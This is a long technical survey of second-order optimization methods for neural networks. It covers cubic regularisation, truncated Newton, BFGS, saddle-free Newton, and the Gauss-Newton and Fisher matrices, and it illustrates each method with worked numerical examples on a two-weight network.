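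Setting the model's gradient to zero gives (H + ½M‖s‖I)s = −g, a damped Newton step with δ = ½M‖s‖. Nesterov and Polyak prove that H + ½M‖s‖I is PSD at the model's global minimum. In the two-weight network, K is 6 within distance 2 of the origin. With M = 6, the step from (0.3, 0.3) has length 0.50 and δ = 1.50, and it is almost identical to the trust-region step for Δ = 0.5. The model guarantees a decrease of at least 0.159, and the loss falls by 0.250. At the origin, the method moves a distance of ⅓ along the diagonal and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.446.

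Nesterov and Polyak show that the method escapes in this way from any saddle with an invertible Hessian. If it comes close to the saddle at a loss no lower than the saddle's, its next step takes the loss below the saddle's by a fixed amount. The loss never rises afterwards, so the method cannot return.

Their main guarantee is that the method reaches an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is small and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is strongly negative. Within k steps, it visits a point where the gradient is at most of order k^(−2/3) and the most negative eigenvalue has magnitude at most of order k^(−1/3). *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) restates this as a number of steps proportional to ε^(−3/2), where ε is the target size of the gradient. The standard bound for gradient descent is proportional to ε⁻². For ε = 10⁻⁴, the two bounds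 are 10⁶ and 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants, though a cubic step takes far more computation than a gradient step.

Such a point need not be near a minimum. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016) describes it as one that "looks similar" to a local minimum up to second derivatives. The saddle at the origin of the three-layer loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² is an example, because its Hessian is zero.

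In practice, K is usually unknown, so Nesterov and Polyak double M whenever the loss fails to fall and halve it after a success, which requires solving the cubic model about twice per step. *Parameter-Free Cubic-Regularized Newton Method* (2026) is an attempt to do without such constants. The cubic model can also have poor local minima. Nesterov and Polyak find the global minimum by solving a one-dimensional equation for the length of the step, but this involves inverting damped Hessians.

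For large problems, the cubic model can be minimised with plain gradient descent. *Gradient Descent Efficiently Finds the Cubic-Regularized Non-Convex Newton Step* (Carmon and Duchi, 2016) proves that this approaches the model's global minimum under mild conditions. Each inner step needs only one Hessian-vector product, because the model's gradient is g + Hs + ½M‖s‖s.

### Truncated Newton and conjugate gradients

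Truncated Newton methods also avoid factorising H. They run the conjugate gradient method on Hs = −g and stop before it converges. Each iteration chooses a direction d, computes Hd, and moves along d by ‖r‖²/(dᵀHd), where r = −g − Hs is the residual. The method already computes dᵀHd, so checking its sign requires no extra Hessian-vector products. If dᵀHd is zero or negative, the curvature along d is not positive and the quadratic model has no minimum in that direction, so the step-length formula no longer applies.

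Erway and Gill describe the usual response to a direction d of negative curvature, the Steihaug-Toint method, which follows d to the edge of the trust region and stops. At (0.3, 0.3), the first direction is the negative gradient, and the curvature along it is −0.73. The method therefore goes to the edge in its first iteration. With a radius of Δ = 0.5, this step is the exact solution of the trust-region problem.

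The conjugate gradient method searches only the directions that repeated multiplication by H can produce from the gradient, so it can miss negative curvature elsewhere. *A New Matrix-Free Algorithm for the Large-Scale Trust-Region Subproblem* notes that Steihaug's method cannot handle the hard case. At (1.072, 1.072), it finishes in one iteration without detecting the curvature of −0.149. The exact trust-region solution lowers the model further, but not always the loss. Here Steihaug's step lowers the loss to 0.00009, compared with 0.005 for the exact solution, which moves mostly along the valley.

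*Second-order Optimization for Neural Networks* (Martens, 2016) adapts truncated Newton to neural networks under the name Hessian-free optimization. It treats stopping conjugate gradients early as a form of damping. The method multiplies by the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of H, so it never encounters negative curvature.

### BFGS and its curvature condition

Quasi-Newton methods build a substitute B for the Hessian from changes in the gradient. If a step s changes the gradient by y, the new matrix must satisfy Bs = y, as the Hessian of a quadratic loss would. It follows that sᵀBs = sᵀy, so B can be positive definite only if sᵀy is positive. This is the curvature condition. BFGS, the best-known quasi-Newton method, uses the update

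B_new = B − (B s sᵀB)/(sᵀB s) + (y yᵀ)/(sᵀy)

If B is positive definite, the first two terms together have zero curvature along s and positive curvature in every other direction. If sᵀy > 0, the last term adds positive curvature along s, so B_new is also positive definite. The Wolfe conditions guarantee sᵀy > 0 because they require the slope along the step to increase.

A step from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5) fails the condition, with sᵀy = −0.041, because the slope is still getting steeper. A step from the same point to (0.9, 0.9) passes, with sᵀy = 0.122, and BFGS then estimates the curvature along the diagonal as 0.17. This is the average over the step, and the curvature is −0.73 at the start and 1.43 at the end. The line search has made the step long enough for the average to be positive, so the estimate doesn't show the negative curvature.

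Methods that ignore negative curvature cannot leave a saddle point itself, where the gradient is zero, but they can move away from it when they start nearby. Dauphin and colleagues argue that such methods cannot escape saddle points, which is too strong for these nearby starts. Where the gradient is nonzero, a positive definite B always gives a downhill direction, and on the diagonal of the two-weight network that direction leads away from the saddle. BFGS does, however, lose the information that the curvature there is negative.

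### The case against damping

Lim and Roosta (2023), in *Complexity Guarantees for Nonconvex Newton-MR Under Inexact Hessian Information*, argue that damping often does more harm than good. Their Newton-MR method replaces conjugate gradients with MINRES, which minimises ‖Hs + g‖ and works even when H is indefinite. At each MINRES iteration, the method checks the curvature along the residual r. If the curvature is very small or negative, the method moves along r; otherwise it continues to an approximate Newton step. They prove that both directions point downhill.

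A line search then sets the distance, and along r it may lengthen the step as well as shorten it. At (0.3, 0.3), r is the negative gradient. If the search starts from a step size of 1 and doubles it while the loss falls enough, it settles on 2. Both weights move to 0.846 and the loss falls to 0.040.

Lim and Roosta added damping of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to this method on a CIFAR-10 classification task. They found that damping "almost always" made performance worse, whether they used the full Hessian or estimated it from 10% or 5% of the data. They argue that this is because damping suppresses the directions with small eigenvalues.

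The result has limited scope because the model was a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of the pixels, with no hidden layers, and Newton-MR already handles negative curvature by other means. The experiment therefore shows the drawback of damping when there is little for it to correct. In further experiments on networks with up to 1.6 million weights, Newton-MR with a suitable sample of the data matched or beat a damped conjugate gradient method, a trust-region method and a limited-memory BFGS. The damped conjugate gradient method did poorly, but it also used a different solver, so damping may not be the reason.

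Shea and Schmidt (*Don't Be So Positive*, 2024) propose leaving the Hessian unmodified and allowing negative step sizes. If the direction points uphill, the line search moves backwards along it. From (0.3, 0.3), the reversed Newton step moves both weights to 0.674 and lowers the loss to 0.149. They object to damping, trust regions and cubic regularisation because all three amount to adding a multiple of the identity matrix and lose curvature information.

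They tested negative step sizes with SR1, a quasi-Newton method whose matrix can have negative eigenvalues, by training small networks on 14 datasets. Negative step sizes gave a lower training error than damping on 10 of the 11 datasets where the damped version finished. On the other three, the eigenvalue computations for damping exceeded the time limit. Negative step sizes also beat Adam on nine datasets, tied on one and lost on four. The datasets had fewer than 50,000 examples each, and the comparison covers training error only.

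Shea and Schmidt prove that the gradient approaches zero if the step sizes satisfy a two-sided version of the Wolfe conditions and the directions never get too close to perpendicular to the gradient. This does not rule out convergence to a saddle, where the gradient is also zero. The line search chooses one sign for the whole step, but an indefinite Hessian can make only some of the step's components point uphill. If the step points downhill overall, the search keeps its sign, and the step still climbs along the directions of negative curvature. If the search reverses the step, it also reverses the components that were correct.

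### Minibatches and approximate Hessians

The guarantees above assume an exact gradient and usually an exact loss for testing the step. Errors in the Hessian alone are less serious because, as long as g is the full gradient, any positive definite substitute for H still gives a downhill direction, and a line search can then find a step length that lowers the loss.

This protection fails when the gradient is wrong. In the earlier example with targets 0 and 2, suppose both weights start at 0.9. Descending the full gradient would increase the weights, but a minibatch containing only the example with target 0 gives a step that decreases them. With δ = 1, the damped minibatch step moves both weights to 0.687. The minibatch loss falls from 0.328 to 0.112, but the full loss rises from 0.518 to 0.639. The ratio of actual to predicted decrease on the minibatch is 1.08, so a trust-region method with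 a region of that size would accept the step and double the radius. More damping would make the rise in the full loss smaller but would not prevent it.

Lim and Roosta's theory covers an approximate Hessian with an exact gradient and loss. Newton-MR still reaches a small gradient however large the Hessian's error is, although the bound on the number of steps gets worse as the error grows. The bound is proportional to ε⁻², where ε is the target gradient norm, which is the same order as for gradient descent. Lim and Roosta note that no second-order method can improve on this order if the only smoothness assumption is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. The faster rate for cubic regularisation also requires a limit on how fast the Hessian changes.

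Guarantees about negative eigenvalues are more fragile because sampling error can give a small eigenvalue the wrong sign, and further computation with the same estimate cannot correct it.

*Generalized Random Direction Newton Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization* (Pachal, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder setting, in which the gradient and Hessian must both be estimated from noisy values of the loss. Its Newton method first projects the estimated Hessian onto the positive definite matrices. A cubic version provably converges to an approximate second-order stationary point using a number of measurements proportional to ε^(−(7/2 + 2/k)), where a larger k makes each estimate less biased but requires more measurements for it. The exponent of 1/ε stays above 7/2 however large k is, compared with 3/2 for the number of steps in the exact case. Backpropagation gives much better gradient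 estimates than this, so the bound is pessimistic for minibatch training.

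## Can an optimizer use negative curvature instead of removing it?

Damping, trust regions and cubic regularisation all add to the Hessian's eigenvalues until none is negative. Saddle-free Newton instead replaces each eigenvalue with its absolute value, so it moves downhill along directions of negative curvature. The method did well on small networks. However, the size of a negative eigenvalue is a poor measure of how far to step, and the method has rarely been used on large models.

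### The absolute-value step

Let |H| be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as H and the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The saddle-free Newton step is

s = −|H|⁻¹g

Along eigenvector i, the step is −gᵢ/|λᵢ|. This equals the Newton step where λᵢ is positive and has the same length but the opposite direction where λᵢ is negative. Dauphin and colleagues note that textbooks had already suggested taking the absolute values of the eigenvalues, but say they knew of no proper justification for it.

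At (0.3, 0.3) in the two-weight network, the step divides 0.273 by 0.73. Both weights move to 0.67 and the loss falls from 0.414 to 0.149. The negative step size of Shea and Schmidt gives the same result there, because the gradient lies along a single eigenvector. At (0.4, 0.2) it has components along both, and the methods differ:

| Method | New weights | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| No step | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.423 |
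| Newton | (−0.084, −0.042) | 0.496 |
| Newton, whole step reversed | (0.884, 0.442) | 0.186 |
| Saddle-free Newton | (0.676, 0.666) | 0.151 |

Reversing the whole step pushes the weights further apart, whereas saddle-free Newton reverses only the component that pointed uphill.

Close to a saddle, the slope along an eigenvector is about λᵢ times the distance from the saddle, so saddle-free Newton, which divides by |λᵢ|, takes a step about as long as that distance. Each step roughly doubles the distance along directions of negative curvature, however weak the curvature is. From (0.001, 0.001), the weights pass 0.3 in nine steps, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 60. If the curvature were −0.001 instead of −1, gradient descent would need about 6,900 steps to double the distance once. At the saddle, the gradient is zero and saddle-free Newton does not move, but a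 trust-region or cubic step would still move the weights.

The method still needs a way to control its step length. At (0.67, 0.67) both eigenvalues are positive, so the next step is an ordinary Newton step. The curvature along the diagonal is only 0.36, so the step overshoots to (1.69, 1.69), where the loss is 1.71. Adding damping of 1 to |H| would shorten the step to end at (0.94, 0.94), where the loss is 0.006.

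### Deriving it from a trust region

Changing the sign of an eigenvalue means that the step no longer solves the quadratic model, so it needs a different justification. Dauphin and colleagues obtain one by changing what the trust region does. Instead of minimising the quadratic model within a fixed distance, they minimise the linear model gᵀs and use the curvature to decide how far to trust it. The linear and quadratic models differ by ½sᵀHs, so they require

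½|sᵀHs| ≤ Δ

This constraint is hard to handle in more than one dimension. It also fails to limit the step when H is indefinite, because positive and negative curvature can cancel. At the origin of the two-weight network, for example, the curvature along (1, 0) is zero, so the constraint allows a step of any length in that direction.

We can replace |xᵀHx| with the upper bound xᵀ|H|x, where |H| is H with each eigenvalue λᵢ replaced by its absolute value. The bound holds for every vector x. If xᵢ is the component of x along eigenvector i, then |xᵀHx| = |Σ λᵢxᵢ²| ≤ Σ |λᵢ|xᵢ² = xᵀ|H|x, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.

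With the factor of ½ absorbed into Δ, the problem becomes

minimise gᵀs subject to sᵀ|H|s ≤ Δ

If H has no zero eigenvalues, the allowed region is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions of stronger curvature. A linear function reaches its minimum over this region on the boundary, and at that minimum g must be a negative multiple of |H|s. Solving for s gives a positive multiple of −|H|⁻¹g, and Dauphin and colleagues absorb that factor into the learning rate.

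The derivation explains why the step should point downhill and why strong curvature should shorten it. It does not establish how long the step should be, because its constraint only compares the linear model with the quadratic one, and both can be wrong at that distance without violating it.

### The Krylov version and its results

For larger networks, Dauphin and colleagues work in a small subspace:

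1. Starting from the gradient, run the Lanczos recursion to obtain k perpendicular vectors. The subspace they span is called a Krylov subspace. Use the previous weight update in constructing the last vector.
2. Form the k × k Hessian within this subspace, reusing the Hessian-vector products from the first step.
3. Find its eigenvalues and take their absolute values.
4. Try several damping values and take the step that lowers the loss most.
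5. Take a few more steps in the same subspace with the same Hessian, then start again.

This subspace mainly captures strong curvature of either sign, and the weights do not move at all in directions outside it.

The clearest evidence is the earlier comparison on small networks, where saddle-free Newton performed best using exact steps. The damping for both it and damped Newton was selected from the same six values between 0.00001 and 1, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of taking the eigenvalues' absolute values. But damping of at most 1 cannot make an eigenvalue below −1 positive, so damped Newton may have done worse than it would have with larger damping.

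Dauphin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) with seven hidden layers on MNIST. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton with a 500-dimensional subspace reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69 from Hessian-free optimization. A recurrent network with 120 hidden units, trained to predict text one character at a time, also improved sharply after the switch. Damped truncated Newton, started from the same stalled network, had little success.

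These results show that progress was still possible where gradient descent had stalled, but they are weaker evidence that saddles caused the stall. A plateau with small positive curvature would also slow gradient descent, and saddle-free Newton would cross it quickly. Optimizers also don't always need to follow negative curvature to reach a minimum. On the torus problem where exact Newton often stopped at saddles and maxima, Rowan found that both BFGS and saddle-free Newton reached a minimum from every start.

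### Avoiding the full eigendecomposition

Later methods were designed to apply |H|⁻¹ more efficiently. *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* (2015) uses the identity |H|² = H² to compute products of |H| with vectors by solving a differential equation that involves H². It then finds the step with conjugate gradients. This avoids storing H or computing its eigenvectors, but each conjugate gradient iteration requires solving the differential equation numerically.

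*Inexact Newton Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) describes low-rank saddle-free Newton, which approximates only the r eigenvalues of largest magnitude. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues multiply the Hessian by r random vectors at once, which suits parallel hardware better than the Lanczos recursion, where each product depends on the one before. They use these products to find a subspace that contains most of the strong curvature. Within that subspace, the step along eigenvector i is −gᵢ/(|λᵢ| + δ). In the remaining directions, the step is −g/δ, which is gradient descent.

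When used to retrain an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, the method with r = 40 reached 75.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.2% for stochastic gradient descent and 69.0% for Adam. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.8%, compared with 91.5% for both. Each step required 672 evaluations of the network on a single example, instead of 32, but all methods had the same total number of evaluations.

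The improvement is large, but the experiment does not show that negative curvature produced it. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues did not compare their method with a version that ignores negative eigenvalues, and rescaling the positive ones could also have helped. All the learning rates were constant, which may have held back the simpler methods. One CIFAR-10 run diverged at the start, and they replaced it with a run using another random seed. They also had to use a learning rate of 0.00001, since rates above 0.0001 were unstable.

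The method relies on the eigenvalues falling quickly. On the CIFAR-100 task, they fell by two to three orders of magnitude within the first 40. On the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose eigenvalues stay similar in size, the method converged in 15 steps with all ten eigenvalues but performed very poorly with nine. The method may also work poorly on language models, because in the tail of the spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured, the rank has to increase about 1,200-fold for the eigenvalues to fall a hundredfold.

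Oldewage, Clarke and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks*, avoid a low-rank approximation. For a single number, |λ| = √(λ²). Likewise, |H| is the positive semidefinite square root of H², and its inverse has a power series:

|H|⁻¹g = (1/√V) Σₖ cₖ (I − H²/V)ᵏ g

The coefficients cₖ are 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and V is a constant larger than the biggest eigenvalue of H². Each new term takes two Hessian-vector products. At (0.3, 0.3) with V = 1, five terms move each weight to 0.671, close to the exact 0.674.

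The series converges much more slowly for small eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue of 0.01 or −0.01, the full series multiplies the slope by 100, but with V = 1 the first 100 terms multiply it by only about 11. Stopping early therefore acts like damping and removes much of the method's advantage in flat directions. Oldewage and colleagues use a standard technique to speed up convergence, but on their larger problems, adding many more terms did not necessarily help, which they attribute to accumulating numerical errors.

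Their smallest experiment, on the UCI Energy regression dataset, allowed exact calculations. Exact Newton diverged rapidly. Exact saddle-free Newton reached a lower training loss than Adam or K-FAC (which uses a layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix), but took longer to get there. When they added K-FAC's adaptive step sizes and damping, and its averaging of curvature over time, saddle-free Newton became much faster and had the best training and test losses of all the methods.

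The series version, which approximates the absolute value, lost much of the advantage of using it exactly. On three larger image tasks, including a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it was competitive but never the best. One reason may be that it never stores the matrix, so it cannot average curvature across minibatches.

### How far to move along a negative direction

Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, tested the assumption behind the formula. They trained a LeNet (an early convolutional network) with 3.3 million parameters on MNIST. At various points in training, they computed the Hessian's most positive and most negative eigenvalues and the corresponding eigenvectors, then measured the true loss along each eigenvector.

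They first checked how long these directions last. They took the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and found that the curvature along each one followed the current largest eigenvalue throughout the 10,000 steps they examined. But the curvature along the most negative direction at step 2,500 was positive at many other steps. An optimizer that averages its curvature estimates over many steps can therefore capture the strongest positive directions, but may average away the negative ones.

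The quadratic model was also less accurate along directions of negative curvature. Alain and colleagues moved a distance α times the slope along each eigenvector. In the direction of largest positive curvature, the model stayed acceptable up to α = 1. In the direction of most negative curvature, it failed once α exceeded about 0.05. The model must fail at some distance along a negative direction, because its predicted loss falls forever and the true loss cannot go below zero. The training steps were short enough for the model to hold, so the problem arises for an optimizer that takes longer steps.

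They then searched for the value of α that lowered the loss most. For positive eigenvalues it was close to 1/λ, as Newton's method assumes. For negative eigenvalues it appeared unrelated to 1/|λ|, and often much larger. The two-weight network has the same problem along its diagonal:

| Both weights | Curvature along (1, 1) | 1/\|λ\| | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 999 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
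| 0.57 | −0.025 | 39.5 | 1.12 |

The saddle-free step is far too short from a starting point of 0.001. From 0.57, it is 35 times too long and raises the loss from 0.228 to about 31,000. Where the curvature is negative, the quadratic model has no minimum, so the distance to the loss's minimum depends on how the curvature changes along the way. Alain and colleagues suggest that an optimizer may need the third derivative to choose the step length. Cubic regularisation makes partial use of it, through a bound on how quickly the Hessian can change.

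The largest improvements available along any single eigenvector were in directions of negative curvature. These improvements stayed about the same size throughout training, while those along positive directions shrank, which suggests that the optimizer was not exploiting the negative directions. The total improvement available was still greater along the positive directions because there were many more of them. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) also reports that moving along negative directions after training can reduce the loss substantially.

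The study covers one network, one dataset, one optimizer (RMSProp, a relative of Adam) and only the training loss. It omits the more than 99.99% of eigenvalues closest to zero, where 1/|λ| is largest and the saddle-free step is therefore longest. Within those limits, the sign of a negative eigenvalue is useful because it shows that the Newton step needs reversing, but the eigenvalue's magnitude does not give the right step length.

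An optimizer can take steps along negative curvature separately from its ordinary updates. Alain and colleagues propose keeping a running estimate of the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue and alternating ordinary updates with steps along it, using a separate learning rate for each. They did not test this. Curtis and Robinson published a similar method in 2019, which Oldewage and colleagues describe as alternating gradient steps with steps along the direction of most negative curvature.

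### What happens without the absolute value

*SASSHA* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent test. Its optimizer estimates only the diagonal of the Hessian, takes the absolute value of each entry, averages these values over time and divides by the square root of the average. It also looks for flat minima by evaluating the gradient and Hessian at a nearby point of higher loss.

When they removed the absolute value and trained a ResNet-32 image classifier, the training loss settled at a higher value. The Hessian there had many negative eigenvalues, and they conclude that the optimizer had converged to a saddle. (The dataset is CIFAR-100 in their text but CIFAR-10 in the figure caption.) Negative eigenvalues alone do not establish a saddle, but the higher loss shows that the absolute value helped training.

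It is less clear why. Taking the absolute values of the Hessian's diagonal entries is different from taking the absolute values of its eigenvalues. In the two-weight network, the diagonal entries of H are w₂² and w₁², which are never negative even where H is indefinite, so taking their exact absolute values would change nothing.

Estimated entries can be negative, however. Shin and colleagues use Hutchinson's method, which multiplies H by a random vector, usually of +1s and −1s, and then multiplies each entry of the result by the vector's matching entry. At (0.3, 0.3), the estimate for both weights is −0.73 if the random signs agree and 0.91 if they differ. The average is the true value, 0.09, which would make a plain Newton-type step far too long. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.82, which makes the step a reasonable length. The absolute value can therefore prevent both reversed steps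 and very long ones, and the ablation does not separate these effects. Shin and colleagues also do not explain how the version without the absolute value handled square roots of negative entries.

This result is compatible with the LeNet measurements. An optimizer can benefit from correcting the sign of a step even if the eigenvalue is a poor guide to the step's length. Taking a square root makes the step depend less on the eigenvalue's estimated magnitude. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, this gave 72.1% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for damping.

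### Obstacles at scale

The most obvious obstacle is computation. *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) reports that none of the several Krylov methods tried in preliminary experiments on minibatches produced a better optimizer. The Hessian-vector products took too much computation for the quality of the directions they gave.

Taking absolute values protects saddle-free Newton from minibatch noise that flips the sign of a curvature estimate, but not from noise that shrinks its magnitude. In the earlier example, where a minibatch turns a curvature of 0.01 into −0.01, the method still takes the right step. But if the estimate is ±0.0001, the step is a hundred times too long. Damping limits this error but also slows the escape along directions of weak negative curvature.

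Saddle-free Newton has less room to improve on gradient descent along strongly negative directions, because gradient descent already escapes quickly along them. Cai and colleagues found that after the early warm-up phase of language-model pretraining, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. With a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, gradient descent takes about seven steps to double its distance from a saddle along a direction whose negative curvature is a tenth the size of that eigenvalue. If the negative curvature is a thousandth the size, doubling takes about 700 steps. Saddle-free Newton can help most with this weak negative curvature, which is also the hardest to estimate.

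Recent work has mostly favoured dropping the network's own curvature. In *Error whitening*, Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) found that Gauss-Newton did better than a version of Newton's method on small regression, physics and control problems. Their Newton method set negative eigenvalues to zero, so the comparison does not show how saddle-free Newton would have done. Abreu and colleagues also used the Gauss-Newton matrix in their large-scale study of how much second-order information could help language models.

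No one appears to have published a test of full or low-rank saddle-free Newton on a large language model. The closest evidence on transformers comes from diagonal methods such as SASSHA. Shin and colleagues used SASSHA to train a small vision transformer to 69.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 90 passes through the data, while AdamW reached 67.0% in 180. But GSAM, a method that seeks flat minima without estimating the Hessian, reached 69.6%, so the improvement over AdamW may have little to do with negative curvature.

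## Why is the Gauss-Newton matrix safe to invert, and what is lost by using it?

The Gauss-Newton matrix G has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the network's outputs, so a damped Gauss-Newton step always starts downhill. For this reason, most second-order methods for neural networks use G or an approximation to it instead of the full Hessian H. But many of G's eigenvalues are zero or close to it, so the step can still be far too long without damping or a line search. G omits the residual term R, the only source of negative curvature in H.

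### Why G has no negative eigenvalues

G is the average of JᵀAJ over the training examples, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and A is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. A small step along v changes the outputs by approximately u = Jv, so one example contributes

vᵀJᵀAJv = uᵀAu

If the loss is convex in the outputs, A is PSD and uᵀAu cannot be negative, whatever the network computes. An average of non-negative numbers is also non-negative, so G is PSD.

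For squared error, A is the identity matrix and uᵀAu is the squared length of u. Softmax cross-entropy takes slightly more work. As a function of the logits z, the loss for correct answer y is log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_y. Its gradient is p minus a vector with a 1 in position y, where p contains the predicted probabilities. Differentiating again gives

A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

uᵀAu = Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)²

The second line is the variance of uₖ when k is drawn with probability pₖ, so it is never negative. For example, if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising only the first logit gives a curvature of 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. Raising all three logits equally gives zero curvature, because the probabilities do not change.

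### The Hessian of a linearised network

There is another way to obtain G. Replace the network f by its first-order approximation around the current weights θₜ,

f(θₜ) + J(θ − θₜ)

and leave the loss function alone. The approximate outputs are linear in the weights, so R disappears and the Hessian at θₜ is exactly G. A Gauss-Newton step therefore treats the network as linear and the loss as quadratic in the outputs. For squared error the second assumption holds exactly, so the only approximation is the linear network.

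The Gauss-Newton matrix G depends on which computations count as part of the network and which count as part of the loss. Martens follows Schraudolph in recommending that the softmax be treated as part of the loss, as it is above (*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, 2014). G then includes the softmax's curvature and is slightly closer to the Hessian H.

### The Fisher matrix and the natural gradient

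The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a classifier's predicted label probabilities respond to changes in its weights. For each input, we draw a label from the model's own predictions, take the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights, and multiply the gradient by its transpose. F is the average of these products over labels and inputs.

For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is p minus a vector with a 1 in the position of the label. The average of its outer product over labels drawn from the model is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which equals A, so F = JᵀAJ = G. The same equality holds for squared error if we treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Martens shows that F and G agree whenever the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes both cases. The Hessian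 of the loss with respect to the outputs then does not depend on the label, so it is the same whether the label comes from the model or the data.

This equality makes the Gauss-Newton step a natural-gradient step. Amari's natural gradient, F⁻¹g, is the direction of steepest ascent when distance is measured by the change in the model's predictions instead of the change in its weights. A small weight change d changes the predicted distribution by about ½dᵀFd, measured in KL divergence. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ therefore allows long steps in directions that barely affect the predictions and short steps in directions that affect them strongly.

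For infinitesimal steps, the path of the model's predictions does not depend on how we parameterise the network. Real steps are finite and straight in weight space, so this holds only approximately. Martens argues that it is more useful to regard the natural gradient as a second-order method that uses G in place of H, because that view explains why it needs damping.

### The empirical Fisher

Many optimizers replace F with the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the training data instead of labels drawn from the model. It is the average outer product of the per-example gradients that training already computes. It is PSD, but in general it equals neither F nor G. For cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton construction gives the empirical Fisher if the softmax is counted as part of the network instead of the loss.

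In the two-weight network, the empirical Fisher is e²G, where e is the error, so it shrinks toward zero as the fit improves. At (1.01, 1.01) the loss is 0.0002. A Gauss-Newton step from there moves both weights to 1.00005, but a step using the empirical Fisher moves them to −23.6, where the loss is about 155,000. Martens makes the same point with the one-parameter loss ½θ². The Fisher is 1 there and the empirical Fisher is θ², so the empirical Fisher step grows without limit as θ approaches the minimum, and the method cannot converge with a fixed learning rate.

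Adam and related optimizers use the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, but they take its square root and average it over many steps, both of which reduce the problem.

### A downhill step can still be too long

At (0.3, 0.3), G has curvature 0.18 along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1), so it has no inverse. The gradient g has no component along (1, −1), so we can still define an undamped step as the limit of −(G + δI)⁻¹g as δ shrinks to zero. This step starts downhill but overshoots the minimum at (1, 1), taking both weights from 0.3 to 1.82 and raising the loss from 0.414 to 2.65.

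The overshoot comes from linearising the network. The linearised output starts at 0.09 and rises by 0.6 for each unit added to both weights, so it reaches the target of 1 when both are 1.82. But the real output is the product of the weights, which is 3.3 at that point.

Damping shortens the step:

| δ | Damped curvature along (1, 1) | New value of each weight | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
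| 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.21 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

With the Gauss-Newton matrix, any δ above about 0.07 lowers the loss, whereas the exact Hessian required about 0.98. Along the diagonal, R is −0.91, so dropping it is equivalent to adding 0.91 to H's curvature. This extra damping shrinks as the error does.

On the diagonal, the undamped step replaces each weight w with ½(w + 1/w), the ancient method for computing the square root of 1. Starting from 0.3, the iterates are 1.82, 1.18, 1.01 and 1.0001, so the method recovers from its bad first step. The first step is much worse closer to the saddle. Starting from (0.001, 0.001), it moves both weights to 500, where the loss is about 31 billion, and the method takes another 11 steps to get within 0.01 of the minimum.

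Cross-entropy can also produce very long steps, because A shrinks when the model is confident, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model with one logit gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01. The slope is −0.99 and the curvature is 0.0099, so the Gauss-Newton step raises the logit by 100, although raising it by about 9 would bring the probability to 0.99. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (2025) proves that, for a small logistic model whose logits are squared weights, the regularised Gauss-Newton update diverges above a certain learning rate. The lower rate needed for stability makes convergence slow.

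A line search also works in the two-weight example. Halving the undamped step takes both weights to 1.06 and reduces the loss to 0.007. But in a large network, halving the step also shortens components that were already a good length. Martens reports that damped steps made much more progress than undamped ones, even when the undamped steps were rescaled to the best length.

### Hessian-free optimization

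Martens introduced Hessian-free optimization, the truncated Newton method that applies conjugate gradients to G, in 2010. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the name refers to the solver's use of matrix-vector products instead of a stored matrix. Each iteration needs a product Gv, which takes three steps:

1. Differentiate the network forwards along v to get Jv, the change in the outputs.
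2. Multiply by A. For cross-entropy, this takes only the predicted probabilities.
3. Backpropagate the result through the network, which multiplies it by Jᵀ.

At (0.3, 0.3) with v = (1, 0), the first step gives 0.3, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third gives (0.09, 0.09), which is the first column of G. The computation is similar to ordinary backpropagation.

*Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization* (2013) describes how the method approximately solves (G + δI)s = −g, then adjusts δ by comparing the actual decrease in the loss with the predicted decrease, much as a trust-region method adjusts its radius. In the running example, the model predicts that the undamped step will lower the loss by 0.414, but the loss rises by 2.23, so the method would increase δ. At δ = 0.5, the loss falls by more than the model predicts, so the method would reduce δ.

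Martens also preconditioned the conjugate gradient solver with the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, raised to the power ¾. The empirical Fisher's wrong scale does little harm there, because the conjugate gradient method computes its own step lengths. The first experiments were on classifiers and autoencoders, and later work extended the method to recurrent networks.

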